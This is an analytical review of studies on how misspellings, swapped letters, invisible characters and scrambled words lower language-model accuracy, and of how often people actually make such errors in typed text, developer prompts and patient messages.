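Rerunning a benchmark with noise measures how far accuracy falls, but doesn't show why reading "nusre" instead of "nurse" causes a model to fail. One explanation is that the tokenizer splits the misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces, which disrupt the rest of the computation. Another is that the edit removes or changes information the model needs, as it would for a person. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* argues for the first explanation. However, Zhuo and colleagues found that some models still solve most problems with nearly every word scrambled, which is hard to explain if the splitting causes the errors.

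### Losses from one wrong letter in a word

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each selected word, they either replaced one character with a keyboard neighbour or swapped two adjacent characters. A third kind of edit added fillers such as "um". The tasks were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing the better of two ways to do something practical), HellaSwag (choosing one of four continuations) and GSM8K (mathematics problems).

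The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models. Each pair gives the score with keyboard slips, then with swaps.

| Task | Clean | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 | 80.9, 82.5 | 76.7, 78.7 | 67.1, 68.9 | 56.4, 62.1 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 70.8, 70.6 | 63.3, 63.4 | 53.3, 54.4 | 48.9, 50.4 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 51.3, 52.5 | 48.0, 46.7 | 37.8, 36.0 | 29.5, 29.7 |
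| GSM8K | 68.6 | 62.0, 54.9 | 55.7, 44.4 | 38.2, 23.3 | 19.1, 11.2 |

Accuracy fell at every step. Fillers changed a model's score on any task by at most 2.2 points, so extra words alone do little harm.

These losses are surprisingly large. At a 10 per cent word rate, keyboard slips lowered scores by 13 points on average, compared with 2.4 in the French benchmark, which protects numbers. Protecting numbers can't explain the whole difference, because PIQA rarely depends on them and its scores still fell by 16 points. At 30 per cent, the models did no better than chance on PIQA, although most people could read a text with one wrong letter in three words out of ten. The edits may also have changed parts of the prompt that the French study protected, such as the markers that structure a task. In PIQA, the two options can differ by a single word, so a slip in that word could do more damage than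 usual.

### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the 10 per cent rate, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. With reasoning off, average accuracy fell from 90.8 per cent to 81.5 with keyboard slips and 85.8 with swaps. With reasoning set to high, it fell from 90.5 per cent to 75.8 with keyboard slips and 81.8 with swaps. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage because early misreadings spread through a longer calculation.

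The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Each task had only 100 questions, and the published results have no margins of error. With keyboard slips, the model lost a net 37 answers out of 400 without reasoning and 59 with it. If the two runs are independent, the difference of 22 has a standard error of at least nine answers, and probably more, because some answers also flip from wrong to right.

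The effect of reasoning also isn't consistent across tasks. Reasoning increased the loss from keyboard slips from 6 points to 23 on HellaSwag, but halved it from 16 to 8 on PIQA. In an older model, GPT-4o, writing out the reasoning instead reduced the average loss from keyboard slips from 9.7 to 5.7 points on the three tasks other than mathematics. This fits the small benefit that Romanou and colleagues found for Claude.

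### Fragments and attention

Zhu and colleagues looked at attention to explain the losses. A language model processes text in layers, and in most of them each token collects information from the tokens before it. Attention is the set of weights, adding up to one, that determines how much comes from each token. They theorized that the fragments of misspelled words draw attention away from the words that matter, which they called attention diversion. They also measured the share of attention that goes to damaged tokens, which they called the diversion ratio.

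With swaps in 10 per cent of the words, the diversion ratio was 10 per cent for Llama, 12 for Mistral, 19 for Gemma and 31 for Qwen. Whether these ratios are high depends on the share of tokens that are damaged. If one word in ten splits from one token into two, the fragments make up 2 of every 11 tokens, or 18 per cent. Only Qwen's attention to the fragments is clearly above that share. The comparison is rough, because models also give some attention to fixed positions such as the first token.

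The amount of diverted attention doesn't predict the damage either. Llama had the lowest diversion ratio but lost the most accuracy to keyboard slips. Within Llama, attention shifted less on GSM8K than on BoolQ, yet accuracy fell much further on GSM8K.

A control experiment was meant to separate fragmentation from prompt length. It used Llama 3.1 8B, 500 GSM8K problems and the 10 per cent setting, and it added enough neutral words to one version to match the token count of the misspelled ones:

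| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral words | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard slips | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues say that the comparison between keyboard slips and neutral words isolates fragmentation as the cause. But the difference is 2 points, or ten answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Swaps fragmented the text just as much as keyboard slips, yet the model scored 2 points higher with swaps than with neutral words. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps don't fit their explanation and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 questions that the models answered correctly in their clean versions.

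In that regression, an increase of one standard deviation in the text's fragmentation nearly doubled the odds that an answer turned wrong. However, the data combine noise rates from 5 to 30 per cent, and higher rates produce more unreadable words and changed numbers as well as more fragments. Fragmentation would therefore predict errors even if one of the other changes caused them.

### Different losses at the same setting

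The control experiment has a more basic problem, because the same model, benchmark and nominal rate gave very different losses elsewhere in the study:

| Experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K at 10% | Questions | Clean accuracy | Loss from keyboard slips | Loss from swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 1,000, three seeds | 69.8% | 18.0 points | 27.8 points |
| Length control | 500 | 69.4% | 5.2 | 1.2 |
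| Replacing token vectors | 100 | 80% | 38 | not tested |
| Repairing the prompt | 100 | 81% | 16 | 14 |

The difference between the first two rows is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for 500 questions is about 4 points. The questions also seem equally hard, because the clean scores nearly match. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they state that their repair experiments used different questions and prompt templates, and that one further test used a separately written program to make the errors.

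The programs may therefore have produced different amounts of noise at the same nominal rate. In the control, keyboard slips made the average prompt only three tokens longer. In an example from another experiment with the same nominal rate of 10 per cent, the prompt grew from 48 tokens to 63. One example is weak evidence, but publishing the number of words edited in each experiment would show whether the amounts of noise differed.

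Until then, the control can't show what caused the losses of 18 to 28 points in the main results, because the misspellings did hardly any damage in the control.

### Restoring attention and tokens

Another way to find a cause is to undo one effect of the typos inside the model and check whether the correct answer returns. Every token enters the model as a vector called an embedding. In a first test with keyboard slips, Zhu and colleagues replaced about three embeddings in each problem with similar ones from its clean version. Llama's accuracy rose from 42 to 52 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on clean text.

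They then ran the four possible combinations of clean or damaged attention and clean or damaged embeddings, on 100 GSM8K problems with swaps in 10 per cent of the words. Because the damaged prompt has more tokens, a program first matched each damaged token to a clean one. The table gives the loss from swaps and the change after each repair, all in points:

| Model | Loss from swaps | Clean attention only | Clean embeddings only | Both |
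|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring clean attention alone made every model worse, and the drop was significant for all but Mistral. Restoring clean embeddings alone helped significantly only for Llama. Restoring both recovered about half to two thirds of the loss in three models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage the tokens and the attention together, so repairing one without the other fails.

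The results support a weaker conclusion, because combining clean attention with damaged tokens may itself do harm, as this mismatch never occurs in normal use. Running the same test with an edit that barely lowers accuracy, such as adding fillers, would show how much damage comes from combining parts of two runs. Restoring the clean embeddings also restores any numbers the edit changed, such as a 12 that a swap turned into 21, and this would help even if fragmentation had no effect.

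In another experiment, the researchers reduced attention to tokens whose internal vectors were far from the average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points, and they infer that the model uses the fragments of damaged words to reconstruct them. That may be right, but a token's vector can also be unusual because the token is informative, so the change may also have reduced attention to numbers and names.

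### Edited numbers

A typo in a number can change a problem's correct answer. If a swap turns "12 apples" into "21 apples" and the test still uses the original answer, a model that solves the changed problem correctly will be marked wrong.

Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean version of a GSM8K problem. The answer became wrong in 77 per cent of cases where a swap affected a number and in 33 per cent where it did not. Once the analysis accounted for this difference, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the diversion ratio significantly predicted which answers would change.

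They take this to show that typos do the most harm when the model can't recover the damaged evidence from the rest of the text. That is true of a changed number, but a human reader couldn't recover it either, so the 77 per cent is a poor measure of robustness. The 33 per cent is a better estimate of how often misspelled words cause errors, although problems with many numbers may also differ in other ways from problems with few.

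The main results contain another sign that changed numbers matter. The next table compares the losses at the 10 per cent rate, in points, with the three non-mathematical tasks averaged:

| Model | Other tasks: keyboard slips | Other tasks: swaps | GSM8K: keyboard slips | GSM8K: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, average | 13.0 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 2.0 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 11.0 | 1.7 | 4 | 15 |
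| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 16.7 | 4.0 | 9 | 23 |

Outside mathematics, swaps did no more harm than keyboard slips, and they hardly affected the GPT models. On GSM8K, swaps did about two to four times as much harm as keyboard slips. This may be because the keyboard program replaced only letters, so that only swaps could change a number, but the description of the operators doesn't specify whether it did.

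A rough calculation shows that changed numbers could account for most of the 15 points GPT-5.4 lost when it answered without reasoning. If a problem has two numbers with at least two digits, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a swap, at least one number changes in 19 per cent of problems (1 − 0.9²). A model that read every misspelled word correctly could then lose up to 19 points because it solved those problems with the changed numbers.

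The same assumption explains much less of the loss in the open models. If 19 per cent of problems have a changed number, about 41 per cent of correct answers turn wrong overall, compared with 33 per cent if numbers were never changed, so changed numbers would cause only about a fifth of these errors. An experimenter could measure the share directly by rerunning the test with numbers left intact, or by recalculating the answer to each changed problem.

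Zhu and colleagues also varied where the swaps fell. They used GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with an irrelevant sentence added to each problem, and put swaps either in the relevant text or in an equally long irrelevant part. Swaps in the relevant text lowered the score by 21.0 points (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 28.0), while those in the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

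This is good evidence that fragments don't do harm merely by attracting attention, since they attracted it in both versions. It doesn't show how much harm comes from misspelled words, because the relevant text also contains the numbers that determine the answer. A third version, with swaps only in the relevant words and not in the numbers, would separate the effect of misspellings from the effect of changed numbers.

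A small test with Llama 3.3 70B also suggests that fragmentation alone is not enough to cause the damage. The researchers imitated scanning errors in 20 per cent of the words, which fragmented GSM8K problems about three times as much as swaps in 10 per cent of the words. Yet accuracy fell by 2 points with scanning errors and by 16 with swaps. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce more familiar fragments. Changes to numbers may also explain the difference, because a "1" misread as the letter "l" is easy to recognize as an error, whereas 21 in place of 12 is not. The test used only 100 problems, so the 2-point loss is uncertain, but the gap between 2 and 16 is probably real.

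### Spell-checking and self-repair

If misspelled words cause much of the damage, correcting them should help. Zhu and colleagues tried three remedies with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per condition. They report percentages of the lost accuracy recovered, which the table converts into correct answers gained or lost per 100 questions:

| Remedy | BoolQ, keyboard slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard slips | GSM8K, swaps |
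|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers lost without a remedy | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that warns of noise | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model repairs the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

In the French benchmark, a spelling checker recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with a 100-question test. Swaps can also lead a checker to choose a wrong but valid word, which hides the error.

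Self-repair failed on BoolQ because the model rewrote parts of the passage that it needed to answer the question. Limiting repairs to misspelled words might avoid this. On GSM8K, where the texts are short, self-repair recovered half of the loss from keyboard slips.

The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B repair the text for the smaller model. This recovered the whole loss on BoolQ with keyboard slips but nothing in the other three conditions. The GSM8K result is surprising because the larger model could itself solve 90 per cent of the problems with keyboard slips. It evidently understood the damaged words, so its rewritten problems should have helped. Reading a sample of them would show whether it missed errors or introduced new ones.

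Another program looked for damaged words by checking how rare they were, how many tokens they were split into and how poorly a small model predicted them. It detected most of them but restored the original word only 67 to 70 per cent of the time, and it wrongly changed some undamaged words. It didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of eight tests. No such program can restore a changed number, because nothing in "21 apples" shows that the writer meant 12.

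### Scrambled words and invisible characters

Zhuo and colleagues used much heavier edits, also on GSM8K. Their typo operator makes four changes to each selected word, and their shuffle operator puts all the letters in each selected word in random order. Both skip numbers and very short words. A third operator inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, including digits and spaces, which breaks nearly every word into single letters separated by noise.

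The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models tested. One DeepSeek entry is a version that reasons before answering, and the other is an ordinary chat version. The remaining models ran without a reasoning mode.

| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, all | One invisible character | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
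| DeepSeek, chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |

DeepSeek's 90.4 per cent on fully shuffled text is remarkable because people can hardly read such text. But the abstract's claim that many models "maintain notable performance" holds only for some operators and models. Typos in 30 per cent of the words lowered even the best model's score by 20 points, and all the models failed when every word had typos. Shuffling is milder because it keeps every letter, so the model can treat each word as an anagram. The typo operator deletes, replaces and adds letters, which can make the original word impossible to identify. Each of the typo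 operator's four changes, used alone, lowered accuracy by no more than 40 per cent, even when applied to every eligible word.

Reasoning usually reduced the damage in these tests. With typos in 30 per cent of the words, Qwen3-235B scored 68.4 per cent with reasoning and 50.3 without. But on fully shuffled text, it scored 58.0 with reasoning and 71.6 without. Reasoning can help a model work out a damaged word but can't recover a changed number, which may explain part of the contrast with GPT-5.4. This difference doesn't explain GPT-5.4's larger losses on BoolQ and HellaSwag.

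The smaller Qwen models allow the most direct comparison between the two studies. With 30 per cent of words affected, shuffling lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 93.2 to 67.0 per cent. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a single swap in each of 30 per cent of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5 to 16.3 per cent. A single swap is a much lighter edit than a full shuffle, so something other than the severity of the edit must explain the larger loss.

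Changed numbers are one possible explanation. At a 30 per cent rate, a problem with two multi-digit numbers has a 51 per cent chance that at least one of them changes. That could eliminate about half of the correct answers, but Qwen3.5-9B lost four fifths of them. The models, prompts and eligible words also differed, and Zhuo and colleagues allowed very long answers. Running both sets of operators on one model, with and without protected numbers, would show how much each difference matters.

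### How models recover the words

Zhuo and colleagues checked whether a model writes out a clean version of the problem before solving it. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote a correct clean version in 22 per cent of its responses and solved 93 per cent of those problems. It wrote a faulty version in 45 per cent of responses and solved 28 per cent of those problems. In the rest it wrote no clean version and solved 33 per cent. This doesn't prove that writing a clean version helps, because a model that has understood the problem can both copy and solve it.

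Telling the model to repair the text is a better test. When the prompt mentioned the invisible characters and asked the model to remove them, accuracy rose from 43.4 to 66.0 per cent, and with a worked example it reached 78.8 per cent. The benefit was smaller for visible errors. With 30 per cent of words shuffled, the model scored 76.0 per cent when it had to rewrite the problem and 68.8 per cent when it was forbidden to. With typos in 30 per cent of the words, the two scores were almost the same.

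The model wrote each recovered word as a whole, not letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues infer that its layers had identified the word before it began writing. They found that some parts of the attention mechanism focus on visible characters and give little weight to invisible ones. For shuffled words, they suggest that the model's position encoding lets it treat nearby letters as a group. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the encoding.

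### Changed boundaries without changed letters

A typo changes both the letters of a word and the places where the tokenizer splits it. Separating the two requires clean text with unusual token boundaries. Zhuo and colleagues made such text in two ways, by treating every character as a separate token and by splitting each word at a random point before tokenizing the halves:

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Random splits |
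|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | not tested |

Random splits made almost no difference for the two larger models. The drop for Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because Zhu and colleagues used the same model. Splitting every word into single characters lowered its score by 13 points, while swaps in one word out of ten lowered it by 28 points in their main results. The prompts differed, and single letters may be more familiar tokens than fragments such as "rse", but fragmentation alone probably can't explain a 28-point drop.

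Splitting text into more tokens can even help. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2 per cent of the problems. The tokenizer often joined the "A" to a neighbouring letter, which put noise and text in the same token. When they forced every character into its own token, the score was no longer unusually low, even though this fragmented the text more.

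Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied changed token boundaries in more detail with OLMo 2 7B. They replaced some of a text's tokens with shorter ones that spell the same string, so "probable" might become "prob" and "able". They compared this with typos that double a letter or replace it with a keyboard neighbour.

Both kinds of edit moved the model's vector at the end of the prompt away from its position for clean text. As training progressed, this shift shrank in most of the measured layers but grew in the last one. The model therefore learned to treat different splits of the same text as similar, but not identical, even though its training text used only the standard split.

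On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, Jain and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model failed more often with changed token boundaries than with typos. This seems to support Zhu and colleagues, and it shows that changed boundaries alone can harm the model. It doesn't show that they account for most of the harm from a typo, because the two tests didn't change the prompts by the same amount. The typos affected only the plain-language description of the task, while changing the boundaries could also affect the code and lengthened the prompts more.

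A fairer experiment would use three versions of each prompt: the clean text, the text with typos, and the clean text with the same words split into as many tokens as their misspelled forms. The drop in performance from the clean text to the resplit text would measure the effect of the token boundaries, and any further drop on the text with typos would measure the effect of the wrong letters.

### Random and searched tokens at the same positions

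Chan and colleagues instead changed tokens while keeping their number fixed. They searched for harmful replacement tokens and compared them with random ones at the same positions. At the 5 per cent setting, random tokens raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood from 3.92 to 4.81, and the tokens found by search raised it to 5.38. The tokens found by search also changed the model's generated text more (0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for random tokens).

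Neither version splits a word into extra tokens, and both damage the same number of positions, so the difference must come from which wrong tokens the model receives. Fragmentation could still be a further cause of damage.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the damaged run with that head's output from the clean run. (A head is one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer.) The heads that helped most when restored tended to be those that copy the tokens they attend to into the prediction. This is consistent with the model picking up a wrong token and passing it on, but a correlation across the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 doesn't establish that copying is the cause.

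Results for different operators are harder to compare, because the same noise rate can damage different shares of words. At 5 per cent, character noise raised the negative log-likelihood to 6.10, much more than the 4.81 for random tokens, but changing 5 per cent of characters damages about 23 per cent of five-letter words. Word replacement gave 4.67 at 5 per cent and 7.38 at 30 per cent, so linear interpolation gives about 6.6 at 23 per cent. With a similar share of words damaged, wrong letters therefore seem to do slightly less harm than wrong words on this measure. The same comparison for the change in generated text gives 0.54 for characters and about 0.47 for words, which reverses the order, so the evidence doesn't show that either kind of edit is generally worse.

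### A model without a subword tokenizer

If the tokenizer is a large part of the problem, a model without one should cope better with typos. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, built such a model:

1. A fixed rule divides the text into words at the spaces.
2. A small network reads the bytes of each word (one byte per letter in plain English text) and turns them into a single vector.
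3. A large network processes the sequence of word vectors and predicts a vector for the next word.
4. Another small network spells out that word byte by byte.

The large network receives one vector for "nurse" and one for "nusre", so a misspelling never adds pieces to the sequence. The small network can also learn to give similar vectors to words with similar spellings.

Neitemeier and colleagues compared this design with a standard model with a 64,000-entry tokenizer. They trained both on the same text with the same amount of computation, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The new design matched the standard model on ordinary tasks and was significantly more robust to perturbed input. This is better evidence for the tokenizer explanation than a correlation between fragments and errors, because the researchers changed how the model processes text and found that edits did less damage.

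The result doesn't show which part of the change helped. The benefit could come from avoiding extra tokens or from giving similar spellings similar vectors. It could also come from a larger main network, which the new design can use with equal computation because a text has fewer words than tokens. Testing a version that takes spelling as input but still splits misspelled words into several units would help separate these explanations.

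The design should also handle wrong letters better than misplaced spaces or changed numbers. A wrong letter keeps the word count the same, but a misplaced space can split a word, so "nur se" would still reach the large network as two units. Changing 12 to 21 would also remain a problem, because both are well-formed numbers however the model reads them.

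## Noise in text that people actually write

How much this damage matters to users depends on how many errors they make. A two-point loss with noise in 10 per cent of words matters if people often mistype one word in ten, but is nearly irrelevant if hardly anyone does.

### Errors left in typed text

The largest measurements come from copying tests. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) covers 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 short English sentences, nearly all of them using desktop or laptop keyboards. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) covers 37,370 people who did the same task on mobile devices. In both studies, the error rate is the edit distance between the sentence and the finished copy, divided by the length of the longer one, so errors that people corrected while typing don't count.

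Typing researchers treat five characters as a word, so the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *c*)^5, converts these rates into the share of words with at least one error:

| Writers | Characters wrong | Words with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, fastest tenth | 0.71% | 3.5% |
| Desktop, average | 1.17% | 5.7% |
| Desktop, slowest tenth | 1.78% | 8.6% |
| Desktop, limit that 90% of people stay under | 2.66% | 12.6% |
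| Mobile, average | 2.34% | 11.2% |
| Mobile, limit that 75% of people stay under | 3.07% | 14.4% |

The shares in the last column are close to the highest possible, because the formula treats wrong characters as independent of each other. In real typing they cluster, since two swapped letters count as two errors and a skipped word counts as several. If wrong characters always came in pairs within a word, the average desktop writer would damage only about 3 per cent of words and the average mobile writer about 6 per cent.

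The levels proposed earlier for a 40-word prompt (5, 10 and 20 per cent of words) fit this range fairly well. The low level is close to the desktop average and the medium level to the mobile average. The high level corresponds to about 4.4 per cent of characters wrong, a higher error rate than that of at least three quarters of the mobile volunteers. The typo setting in *Brittlebench* damages about a quarter of all characters, over ten times the mobile average.

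People may type differently when they write to a chatbot. The volunteers could see the correct spelling, which prevents errors from not knowing how to spell a word. But they were typing as fast as they could, and the edit distance counts missing capitals and full stops, which many people leave out of messages on purpose. The volunteers came from a website for typing tests and were mostly young. Both studies excluded anyone with more than 25 per cent of characters wrong, and the mobile study excluded people over 61, so the worst error rates are probably missing.

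Palin and colleagues also cite a field study in which Komninos and colleagues followed 12 people for 28 days. Participants averaged about 34 keystrokes, or roughly six words, per typing session and left 1.98 words uncorrected. If all of those were errors, the error rate would be a third of the words, about three times the mobile rate in the table. The count may include names and abbreviations, and 12 people are too few for a good estimate. Still, the copying tests may underestimate the errors in private messages.

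### Prompts written by developers

Prompts inside software appear to be much cleaner. In *PromptSet*, Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) collected 61,448 different prompts from public Python programs that use language models. About 84 per cent of the prompts were in English, and a spelling checker reported nearly 28,000 errors in those. Many were names and programming terms, so the researchers dropped capitalized words and words with underscores, which left 16,989. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33 to 40 per cent to be real errors.

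Pister and colleagues extrapolate from this to a typo in about one of eight prompts. Their numbers imply about 5,600 to 6,800 typos in roughly 50,000 English prompts, or one for every seven to nine prompts. A prompt with three typos counts three times, so the share of prompts with at least one typo is probably lower than one in eight. But the count leaves out typos that form another word, which a spelling checker misses, and misspelled words with a capital letter, which the filter removed.

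The share of words with typos depends on prompt length. One typo per eight prompts is 0.6 per cent of words in 20-word prompts and 0.1 per cent in 100-word prompts, both far below a 5 per cent setting. A low rate is plausible because developers can reread a prompt before they use it. But a program sends the same typo with every request, so its effect doesn't average out. The same is true of the damaged instructions in *PromptRobust*.

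Stray white space is more common than typos. Pister and colleagues found spaces, tabs or line breaks at the beginning or end of 33.5 per cent of the prompts. This is a reason to include padding in a noise test, though perhaps with one stray character instead of the five that *Brittlebench* adds at each end. Some of the collected strings are only parts of prompts, which the program may join to other text, so their white space may be an ordinary gap between words.

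### Messages to chatbots

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a log that could show what people type into a chatbot, unlike copied sentences or developers' prompts. (This Zhao is not the lead author of the MULTYPO study.) The log contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, collected by offering free access to ChatGPT models. A brief search in October 2026 found no published count of typing errors in WildChat or any other chat log, though one may exist.

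Counting the errors in WildChat would take some care. Only 53 per cent of the messages and replies are in English. The average user message has 296 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,609, so a few messages must be extremely long, and people probably pasted much of that text instead of typing it. The checker's false alarms in *PromptSet* also suggest that people would have to verify a sample by hand. One advantage of WildChat over the other sources is that researchers can use its encoded addresses to link conversations by the same user and see how errors differ between people.

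### Errors cluster by writer

A program that edits every letter with the same probability gives all writers the same expected error rate. If Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers had all shared an error rate of 1.17 per cent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, since each typed around 700 characters. The actual standard deviation was 1.43 points. Bunched errors, such as a skipped word, explain some of the excess, but most of it probably comes from differences between people.

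The slowest tenth of desktop typists left two and a half times as many errors as the fastest tenth. A typing course made little difference, as typists who had taken one left 1.02 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 1.23 per cent for those who had not. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) cites Cook (1997), who found that second-language writers made more spelling errors than native speakers, but in similar proportions of each kind. If the same is true of chat messages, a tester could represent these writers by raising the noise rate and keeping the same operators. Palin and colleagues mention that dyslexia and tremor can impair mobile typing, but they give no separate error rates for either condition.

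When errors are concentrated among some writers, fewer messages contain any. Suppose an average of 5 per cent of words contain errors. If every writer has that rate, 13 per cent of 40-word prompts contain no errors. If nine writers in ten have a rate of 2 per cent and the tenth has a rate of 32 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent, but 40 per cent of the prompts contain no errors. A test that gives every writer the average rate therefore includes too many lightly damaged prompts and too few that are clean or badly damaged.

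### Errors that typo programs leave out

On mobile devices, 55.6 per cent of uncorrected errors were replaced characters, 33.3 per cent were missing ones and 11.1 per cent were extra ones. The keyboard slips in the French benchmark include replaced characters, the most common kind, but no missing letters. People leave far fewer errors in their text than they make while typing. In a sample of 783 desktop typists, Dhakal and colleagues counted about three errors per hundred characters, including those the typists later corrected. A tester who took error rates from recorded keystrokes would therefore add far too much noise.

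Autocorrection removes some errors and changes the kind that remain. Among people who used autocorrection, word prediction or swiping, the software automatically corrected 8 per cent of words on average. Those who used only autocorrection left 2.4 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 2.3 per cent for those who used no such aid. People chose their own settings, so these figures don't show that autocorrection is useless. A wrong correction replaces a misspelling with a correctly spelled word that the writer didn't mean. Dictation software makes the same kind of error, which a test that only adds misspellings leaves out.

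People also leave out information. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku declined when patient data was incomplete, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was sensitive to a missing medical history. *Green Shielding* (2026) removed the answer options from medical exam questions, because patients don't provide them, and accuracy fell by 22.2 per cent on one set of questions and 3.9 per cent on another. An anxious tone or a first-person account had smaller effects than changes of content and format. A multiple-choice test with realistic typos can therefore still miss a larger difference from ordinary use, which is that real questions don't come with answer options.

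### Real misspellings in artificial places

A tester can take misspellings from human writing instead of generating them. Belinkov and Bisk did this in 2017 and found that people's errors damaged machine translation, as artificial ones did. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It collects typos that people later corrected in Wikipedia articles and pairs each with its correction. A program then replaces random words in a test set with their misspelled forms.

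The misspellings are natural, but the program still sets how many there are and where they go. They also come from encyclopedia articles, where writers probably take more care than in a chat. A test built this way can show whether the form of an error matters, but not how often errors cause problems for users.

Two earlier results suggest that the form of the errors matters little at low rates. People's misspellings and keyboard slips did nearly equal harm at the low level in Eger and Benz's inference test. The same was true of Wikipedia errors and MULTYPO's typos at 10 per cent in the mathematics test. Clear gaps appeared only at higher rates. A good typo generator may therefore be adequate at the rates people produce, though two comparisons are weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues also had people judge whether MULTYPO's typos looked natural, but natural-looking errors can still be rare.

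### Typos, spacing and tone in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether medically irrelevant features of a patient's message change a model's treatment advice. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. A program inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the whole text to lower or upper case. Llama 3 8B rewrote each message in four other ways: with more uncertain language, with more colourful language, with the patient's gender swapped, and with the gender removed.

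GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each message three times. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test, referral or other resource. Because the models' answers varied by chance, Gourabathina and colleagues reran the unedited messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit, a control that many noise tests lack.

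The table shows what remained for advice about managing at home, in percentage points. "Less care" means that the model switched to advising the patient to stay at home, and the last column covers only the cases where clinicians' answers showed that advice to be wrong.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
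| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

All these figures are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos. Typos made the advice less consistent, but there is only weak evidence that they pushed it towards less care. Colourful language had a larger effect than typos on every measure in the table. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, even though wrong advice to stay at home became more common, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the problem.

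MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 per cent increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine edits. In the paper, that range refers to changes in the advice in either direction. Advice to stay at home increased by about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase for typos was not distinguishable from zero.

### Differences between patient groups

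The study found that, after most edits, the models more often stopped recommending a clinic visit to women who needed one than to men who did. With extra spaces, they made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male ones. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender that the model predicted.

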